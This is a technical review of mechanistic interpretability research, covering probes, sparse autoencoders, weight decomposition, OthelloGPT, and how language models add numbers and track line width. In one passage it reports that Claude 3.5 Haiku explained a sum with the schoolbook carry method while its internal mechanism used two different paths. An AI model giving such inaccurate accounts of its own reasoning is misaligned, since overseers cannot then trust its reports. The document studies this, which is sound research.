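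Interventions can show that a network uses a feature, but researchers have to know which feature to test. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction for either feature, they could flip all the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other. This showed that the network used the hard feature's faint trace. But they knew to look for that trace because they had designed the task. In most studies, researchers choose what to intervene on by looking at which features stand out, so their experiments can confirm that the network uses those features but leave the faint ones untested. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to looking for something under a streetlight because the light is better there.

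### Similar inside, different outside

The same bias distorts comparisons between networks. One popular method measures how far apart a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compares those distances with another network's. By this measure, networks that do the same thing should look more alike than networks that do different things.

Lampinen and colleagues found that networks that compute similar things often don't have similar representations. The representations of two networks that each computed two hard features were less similar to each other than to those of a network that computed only easy features. A network that computed one feature of each kind had representations that closely resembled those of a network that computed only the easy one. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* also found, using an artificial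 language, that models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions.

Braun, Grant and Saxe used elephant-shaped activations to show that networks can behave identically with completely different internal representations. Here, the networks have very similar internal representations but compute different things. Similarity scores, whether high or low, are therefore weak evidence about what networks compute unless we know which features produce them.

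### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, shows how much a computation can differ from its visible form. A toy version encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. Then 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, because 64 − 33 = 31. Someone who has only the 8 and the 31 can multiply 2 by 4 without seeing the original numbers or the answer. They multiply 8 by 31 to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. This is the encrypted form of 8, because 8³ = 512 also leaves 17.

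Real homomorphic encryption schemes support both addition and multiplication on encrypted values, so they can run any calculation built from the two. They are also designed to be infeasible to crack. Lampinen and colleagues use these schemes to argue that a system can compute systematically with features that no straightforward analysis of its activations would reveal. Even a short, orderly program could run on encrypted values, and a probe could not distinguish any of its intermediate values from noise.

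Homomorphic encryption proves that a system can carry out a simple procedure without having simple internal representations, but it is weak evidence of how likely that is in trained networks. It is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may lead trained networks to use more readable formats. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for hiding information. In their experiments, the hard feature was weakly represented, but a linear readout could still detect it.

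### The board inside an Othello network

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing a disc of their own colour, and any opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of that player's discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each move as one of 60 symbols and had to predict a legal next move, without any information about the rules or the board. Its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. They also trained a network on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It did almost as well, so memorised games can't explain the result.

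Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, while nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time. The network seemed to represent the board, but in a complicated form. To test whether the network used this representation, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board.

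The complicated form came from the choice of labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was up to 99.6 per cent accurate.

The difference arises because a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of two facts. A disc is white when exactly one of the statements "this disc is mine" and "it is Black's turn" is true. Even if a layer stores both facts as directions, a linear probe can't combine them to recover the colour, because no linear boundary separates the white cases from the black ones. About 53 per cent of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colours would be right about 76 per cent of the time, which is roughly how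 well the linear probes for colour did.

The new labels also made interventions simpler. Li and colleagues needed repeated small adjustments to flip a disc, but Nanda and colleagues did it by adding a single vector at each layer. The network's predictions for the altered board then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no intervention. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they all learned very similar features of the board.

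A network may represent the board simply but compute it in a complicated way. Nanda and colleagues expected the network to work out the whole board before finding the legal moves, but late in the game it often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. They suggested that it has several circuits, including shortcuts for when few empty squares remain.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 blog post by jylin04 and others, describes the network as computing the board with many separate rules that each cover a small part of it. One rule might mark a few squares as the opponent's whenever a particular move has just been played and the squares next to it are occupied. The researchers could not find a shorter account of how the rules fit together, though they did not rule one out. So although the rules of Othello fit in a paragraph and a weighted sum can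 read the board from the activations, the best available account of how the network computes the board is a long list of separate rules.

### Beliefs that form a fractal

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues reported a representation that looks complicated but has a short explanation. They trained a transformer to predict the output of a simple random machine with three hidden states. Such a machine might have states A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then prints a letter, which matches its new state with probability 0.85 and is each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

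Anyone who sees only the letters can't be sure which state the machine is in. The best they can do is keep a probability for each state and update all three after every letter. They first allow for a possible move, then multiply each probability by the chance that the state would print the letter they saw, and finally rescale so that the total is 1. Starting with equal probabilities, the updates go like this:

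| Letters so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each row is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Each letter moves the point by a fixed rule that squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region near one corner. Longer sequences squeeze those regions into still smaller ones, so the set of all possible points is a fractal, with copies of the overall pattern at every scale.

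Shai and colleagues calculated these points for many sequences and fitted a linear map from the network's activations to them. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal in fine detail, and the pattern emerged during training. Three short update rules, one for each letter, generate the whole fractal, but somebody who plotted the activations without knowing the theory might have seen only an intricate mess.

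The result is less surprising than it looks for this machine, because the probabilities of the hidden states can be worked out from the correct probabilities for the next letter. Any network that predicts well must therefore contain this information by its output, though not necessarily in linear form. A better test is a process in which different beliefs about the hidden state give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues used one that repeatedly generates two random binary digits followed by their exclusive-or. A linear map recovered the different beliefs there too, but only from the combined activations of several layers.

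## Can simpler parts be found in a network, or trained into it?

Researchers can only use a probe to look for features they have already thought of, and nobody has a list of everything a language model represents. Some researchers therefore redescribe a trained network in terms of new parts, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. Others train networks to have few connections.

### More features than dimensions

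Superposition is the main reason to think that a muddled layer might have simple parts. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce it. They trained a tiny network to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h is the squeezed version and Wᵀ is the grid of weights W with its rows and columns swapped. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features if all five were always active. If each feature was zero 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

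A smaller example, with three features in two dimensions, shows why it helps if features are rare. The features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Reading a feature means multiplying the layer's two values by the matching numbers in the feature's direction, adding the results and applying a ReLU.

| Active features | Values in the layer | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
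|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature exactly when it occurs alone, at half strength when two occur together, and not at all when all three do. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1 in 100 of the inputs with an active feature have more than one. The network can therefore represent a third feature with few errors. But the layer's first value rises with one feature and falls with the other two.

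### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to understand. It turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from them:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a learned direction, which researchers treat as a candidate feature, and all the directions together form a dictionary. Training minimises the average of

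‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term is the squared rebuilding error. The second is a penalty that keeps most of the list at zero, and λ sets its strength. Researchers hope that the easiest way to keep both terms small is to find the network's real features.

The penalty can also favour directions that the network doesn't have. Suppose the first two features in the table often occur together. Rebuilding their sum, (0.5, 0.87), from their own directions takes two entries of 1, which add 2 to the penalty. An extra direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87) needs only one entry of 1, so a dictionary with spare capacity will tend to add it.

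For similar reasons, larger dictionaries often replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A dictionary might have one entry for words that start with L and another for "lion", and the general entry may then stay off when the word is "lion". Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a large enough dictionary could have a separate entry for every training example. They tested transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. When they made the dictionary eight times larger, the number of entries in use grew roughly in proportion.

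### Does the dictionary belong to the network?

If a network had one true list of features and autoencoders could find it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if their directions were similar enough. For a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30 per cent were shared. For a much smaller model and autoencoder, 42 per cent were shared. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a single run probably misses features that people could understand.

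Another test is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. A second language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, these predictions were about as accurate for random models as for trained ones.

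Researchers can also check whether autoencoders find the right features by inventing the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs rebuilt about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best found 43 per cent. Almost all the features they found were common ones, which account for most of the variation.

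Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts random or nearly random. These scored 0.87 for how easy their features were to describe, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and did about as well at changing specific facts in a model's output. For one version, this result is less damaging to autoencoders than it seems, because each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. A direction at that limit is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times a new, perpendicular direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning.

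Defenders of autoencoders can reasonably reply that the features that differ between runs matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with about 16,000 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which mostly responded to rare fragments of words and punctuation.

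The unstable features also came from much the same region of activation space in every run, though the individual directions differed. For example, an autoencoder could cover the plane of the weekday circle with many different sets of directions. The two sets of results are compatible, since Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries and found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. But accepting this reply means giving up the idea that every entry is a natural unit of the network. The reply fits Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

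The results on random networks only partly count against autoencoders. Even random weights preserve information about the input, so a feature that responds to one particular word can correctly describe such a network. When Heap and colleagues counted how many different words activated each feature, they found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, but not in random ones. Autoencoders can therefore pick up what a model has learned, but a high score for readable descriptions doesn't show that they have.

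### Taking the weights apart

Braun and colleagues' idea of splitting the weights, not the activations, into simple components avoids some of the problems with dictionaries, but each of their components was as large as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the idea cheaper by splitting each grid of weights into very simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

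Each piece computes one weighted sum of the incoming activations, with weights v, and writes the result along one direction, u. Any grid can be split into such pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method searches for a split in which each input needs as few pieces as possible.

The rotated two-unit network, with u = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ and v = −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂, shows how this can help. Splitting the rotation by output gives one piece for u and one for v, but almost every pair of numbers needs both. Splitting it by input gives one piece that writes h₁ along (0.8, −0.6) and one that writes h₂ along (0.6, 0.8). When the first number is not larger than the second, h₁ is zero and its piece does nothing, so this split needs only about 1.5 pieces on average over all 10,000 pairs. Choosing the split that needs the fewest pieces per pair therefore recovers h₁ and h₂, the readable quantities that the rotation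 had hidden.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey train another small network to predict which pieces an input needs. They then weaken or remove the supposedly unneeded pieces by random amounts, and the output has to stay the same. This test also discourages splitting one mechanism into near-copies, each for its own kind of input. If the method made ten copies, some of the nine unneeded ones would often be partly on during the test, and the output would be too large. The method recovered the mechanisms of toy networks in which the researchers already knew them.

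Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version of the method to a language model with 67 million weights. This version removes pieces at random and also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needed about 205 for each word or word fragment. Making eight times as many pieces available hardly changed the number in use, so the method doesn't seem to split features as transcoders do.

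Many of the pieces had recognisable functions, such as responding to the word "it". Some spanned several of the model's built-in components. A transformer's attention layer has several "heads" that each determine which earlier words to use, and researchers often study them one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that directs attention to recent words across several heads. When they removed one of the pair, attention to those words fell sharply.

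The decomposition is still far from an exact copy. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. A longer search for harmful removals also found some that broke it completely. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such searches wouldn't be desirable, but it is hard to say how much resistance is enough. To follow a single prediction, a person would also have to understand how 205 pieces work together.

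Methods that need fewer resources soon followed. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that looks only for the pieces that process a chosen set of inputs. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a grid of weights with the product of two grids that are mostly zeros, so that each piece reads from and writes to only a few places. They tested this on models of up to 27 billion weights, although they replaced just one grid in the largest. When its replacements were as accurate as transcoders, their method generally gave circuits with fewer connections, and it needed less than 1 per cent as much data.

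### Training with few connections

Researchers can also try to train a network to have simpler parts. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per unit, a feature can't easily spread across many units.

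They compared these sparse models with ordinary ones on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to decide whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model held at its average value. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in the ordinary models. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest intact badly damaged performance on its task.

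The small circuit for closing quotation marks works in two steps. One unit detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the text needs a closing mark, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the other unit's value, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

A circuit for closing nested lists gives a better test of whether people understood the circuit they were reading. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the text so far. Suppose the model closes two lists if the average is above 0.15, and one otherwise. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give 0.2, so the model correctly closes two lists. Among 40 symbols they give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly treat a long nested list as a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit,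 and the full model made it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a leading model.

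Even in sparse models, most individual weights have no short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when that weight mattered. They then tested each rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. The rules passed reliably for about 15 per cent of the non-zero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models and 10 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models.

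Removing connections after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a network that classifies images, then retrained it to recover some of its accuracy. The circuits for recognising particular classes contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole network did. The average circuit included 15 per cent of the nodes in the original network and a slightly larger share in most of the reduced networks. Gao and colleagues also counted connections, so part of their 16-fold difference could arise because their networks had fewer connections overall. But their models had to learn with few connections, and the circuits that the researchers read by hand had few nodes too.

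### Measuring what simplification saves

Because different counts can disagree like this, a single measure that covers both the parts and how they fit together would help. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes description length. It draws a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, then adds the bits needed to describe the diagram to the bits needed to describe the weights inside the boxes.

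The example is a classifier with 64 inputs that identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 × 16 = 48 | 256 × 8 = 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Entangled paths | 10 × 16 = 160 | 208 × 8 = 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Separate paths | 9 × 16 = 144 | 200 × 8 = 1,600 | 1,744 |

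The large box connects all 64 inputs to all four answers. In the entangled version, 32 of the inputs feed four hidden values, which takes 128 weights. The animal answers use those four values, which takes another 8 weights. The colour answers use the hidden values and the other 32 inputs, which takes 72. The last version disconnects the colour answers from the hidden values, which removes 8 weights and a wire. It computes the same thing as the entangled version only if the hidden values made no difference to the colour answers.

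Separating the paths shortens the description by 80 bits, while the earlier step shortens it by 272 even though it leaves the paths entangled. A shorter description is therefore not always a less entangled one. The earlier reduction also depends on how many bits each box or wire takes. At 60 bits each, the entangled version would take 2,264 bits and the single box only 2,228. The version with separate paths is shorter than the entangled one however many bits each box or wire takes, because it has fewer weights and fewer wires.

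Gauderis and colleagues recognise that a shorter description can be harder to understand. They say that a simplification improves an explanation only if

bits saved on the description ≥ extra bits needed to interpret the parts.

Nobody has a good way to measure the right-hand side, which depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the condition always holds if the code gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. But choosing such a code requires already knowing which networks those are, so the proof doesn't show that compression makes networks easier to interpret.

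### What a simpler substitute says about the original

Gauderis and colleagues also sort methods by how closely a simplified version has to match the original network. A typical transcoder has to reproduce the output of each layer it replaces. Some methods only have to reproduce the network's final output, which allows simpler parts but makes it harder to say what those parts correspond to in the original. A sparse model trained from scratch has no original to match.

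The two skull networks produced the same output by different mechanisms, and in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Olah warns that the same may be true of a transcoder and the component it replaces. A substitute may, for example, leave out a step. Suppose a network finds the largest of 9, 4 and 7 by comparing 9 with 4 and then comparing the larger with 7. A substitute that compares all three at once gives the same answer. But if someone changes the result of the first comparison to 5, the original network outputs 7, while the substitute has no such value to change. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar problem in a toy network with a known mechanism. Transcoders that could write to several layers replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that matched the chain's behaviour.

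Splitting the weights keeps a closer link to the original network, because the pieces have to add up to its weights. This requirement doesn't identify the right pieces, since both ways of splitting the rotation add up to the same grid. The evidence that a split is right comes from removing pieces, so the language model decomposition's failure under a longer search weakens the case for it.

Even a circuit taken from a sparse model may not show how that model works. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces Gao and colleagues' main results but presents evidence that the circuits differ from the model's actual computation. Zhang describes two ways this can happen. A search that rewards right answers can find a circuit that follows rules the full network doesn't use. Many networks also rescale their activations at each layer, so removing most of a layer can make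 the remaining parts stronger than normal. Gao and colleagues' removal test shows that a circuit's parts are necessary to the model, but not that the model normally uses them as the isolated circuit does.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the predicted mistake on long nested lists. They may average brackets in the same way, but the mistake is only indirect evidence of this.

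## How do large language models carry out simple tasks?

OpenAI's sparse models have small circuits because the researchers restricted them to few connections. Ordinary language models are trained on huge amounts of general text without that restriction. Researchers have examined how these models do three tasks that are easy to state in a sentence: adding two-digit numbers, working out which month comes six months after August, and starting a new line when the next word won't fit. The models studied date from 2024 or earlier, so the newest ones may work differently.

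### Adding with rules of thumb

Many language models can't start adding numbers column by column, as schoolchildren do, because they read a number like 36 as a single symbol, or token, rather than as two digits. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied what GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and two sizes of Llama 3 (2024) do instead.

To find which components matter for arithmetic, researchers ran a model on one problem, replaced a single component's output with its output for a different problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama 3 8B, only a few attention heads had much effect. These heads copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last token, the equals sign. There, the layers of units in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers fixed the output of every other component at its average,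 these heads and layers kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

About 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for arithmetic. Many of them responded to a recognisable pattern. One was most active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a single feature of the question, such as an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues defined a set of such patterns and counted a unit as matching one if the questions that activated it overlapped enough with those that fit the pattern. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation matched at least one pattern. They call this a "bag of heuristics", in which each heuristic slightly favours some answers and the correct answer gets the most support overall.

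Switching off all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the questions that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and had less effect on other questions. Switching off units from several rules that apply to the same question lowered accuracy further. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such units per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

The rules explain the models' mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected to find too few rules covering the questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong, but those questions had more rules on average than the ones it got right, although the rules' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower. The researchers also chose the list of patterns themselves, so a good match doesn't prove that the network uses that pattern.

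### Adding with a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the same ability in terms of geometry. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B (2024), which answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of sums of numbers from 0 to 99 correctly. The activations for a number a were close to a weighted combination of nine quantities, namely a itself and

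cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

If T had only one value, this would be a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each number is a little further round and a little higher than the last. Here T has four values, so there are four circles, which share one upward direction.

To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the model's activations at that number with the helix's values for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.21. The real activations raised it by 8.34, and the nine directions in which activations vary most raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore carries most of what GPT-J needs for addition. The helix did less well than those nine directions at multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5, so the model probably also represents numbers in other ways.

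Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, using the Clock method from small networks. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last circle would be enough to identify 95, but neighbouring answers are very close together on it, as in the small networks. The circle for period 2 puts 94 and 96 on the opposite side from 95.

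In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. The researchers replaced the inputs of the most important 1 per cent of units with fitted waves and held the other units at their averages. The model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with those units' real inputs.

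They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. Researchers kept revising their account of this same step in modular addition. Methods other than the Clock, such as the Pizza, might also produce a helix for the sum. So there is much better evidence for the helix than for how the model rotates it.

### Adding along two paths

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at a particular output. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's layers of units. For each prompt, they kept the model's own attention patterns and added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from that of the original layers. They then calculated how strongly the active features promoted or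 suppressed one another and the final answer, dropped the weak links, and grouped similar features by hand.

The resulting diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in that model. For example, when Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed Claude's answer to Sacramento.

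For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gives a sum near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gives a sum ending in 5. If the first path narrowed the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 would be the only possibility ending in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation had the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of how it does even a simple task.

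The feature for adding 6 and 9 also helped with tasks that don't look like sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, but stress that even these cover a small fraction of what the model does.

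### Three descriptions of one sum

The first two studies share GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain their different conclusions. A third study of open models shows how rules and circles can describe the same mechanism. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 units in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2 per cent of that layer, that carry out much of the model's addition. Each unit's activity rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and units with the same period write to the same circle.

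Several units that each seem to follow a rule of thumb when viewed alone can together produce a point on a circle. Suppose there is one unit for each last digit, most active when the answer ends in that digit, and each unit pushes the activations towards its digit's position on the circle for period 10. For 36 + 59, the unit for 5 might be fully active and those for 4 and 6 half active. They push towards 180, 144 and 216 degrees respectively. The sideways parts of the pushes towards 144 and 216 degrees cancel, so the total points to 180 degrees, the position of 5.

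Removing the 28 units lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Removing every other unit in the layer lowered it only to 86 per cent, mostly because of errors when both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues think they missed some units with long periods. Removing just the two units for period 2, which separate odd from even answers, made the wrong answers next to the correct one more likely.

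Claude's two paths roughly match this representation. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 give the last digit, while the long-period circles and the straight direction give the approximate size. But nobody has shown that Claude's features come from such circles, so the evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence linking rules to circles in Llama.

The accounts therefore mostly describe different levels of the same process, but one disagreement remains. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use an unordered collection of rules and no robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark think they use a definite algorithm. The clusters in Llama are evidence that the rules are not unordered. But GPT-J gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so it hardly has a robust algorithm either. The models seem best described as using an approximate algorithm made of many overlapping rules.

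### Days and months

The best-known circles in language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year. Engels and colleagues found them in GPT-2 (2019) and Mistral 7B (2023) by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders and plotting the activations reconstructed from each group.

A circle could be two ordinary features plotted together, so Engels and colleagues asked whether any rotation would split the shape into two independent features, or into two that are never active together. A circle can't be split in either way. At its rightmost point, for example, the vertical position has to be zero, so the two coordinates aren't independent. Real activations are noisier, so the researchers measured how close each shape came to splitting. They found few other shapes with a clear meaning and could not tell whether such shapes were rare or their method had missed them.

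They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral got 31 of 49 right and Llama got 29. On the equivalent questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. In early layers, moving the point on the circle to another day and setting the rest of the activation to its average changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about as many as guessing would, so a model can have a simple representation without being able to do the task.

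Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by ordinary addition. It treats August as 8, uses the same units it uses for plain sums to add 6 and get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The experiments above suggest a different method, in which the model starts at August and moves six places round a circle of twelve months.

The researchers showed this by moving part of the model's activations from one question to another. When they moved them from "six months after August" to an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Moving them from "6 + 8" to a question about months produced February. When the model had answered a months question wrongly, 63 per cent of the transfers from that question still gave the correct sum, so many of the mistakes came from converting the sum to a month. The researchers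 didn't work out how the model does that conversion.

The circle of months for the answer doesn't appear clearly at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the circle at the word for the starting day or month. They showed that the model uses the circle to identify that day or month, but not that it calculates the answer by moving around the circle.

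### Deciding where to break a line

Some text has a maximum line width, so a model that predicts it has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the width was 50 characters, the current line had 42, and the next word was "aluminum". With a space and a full stop, the word needed ten characters, but only eight were left, so the model had to predict a line break. The model's input doesn't state the line width or the number of characters in a token.

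The researchers first tried probes and patching but made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They then used an attribution graph to find ten features that represented the number of characters so far. Each feature covered a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and overlapped with its neighbours.

Those features turned out to be pieces of a curve. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among them. A linear probe still accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count, even though the averages did not lie along a straight line. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without making the activations large, whereas on a straight line the 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over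 a huge range of values.

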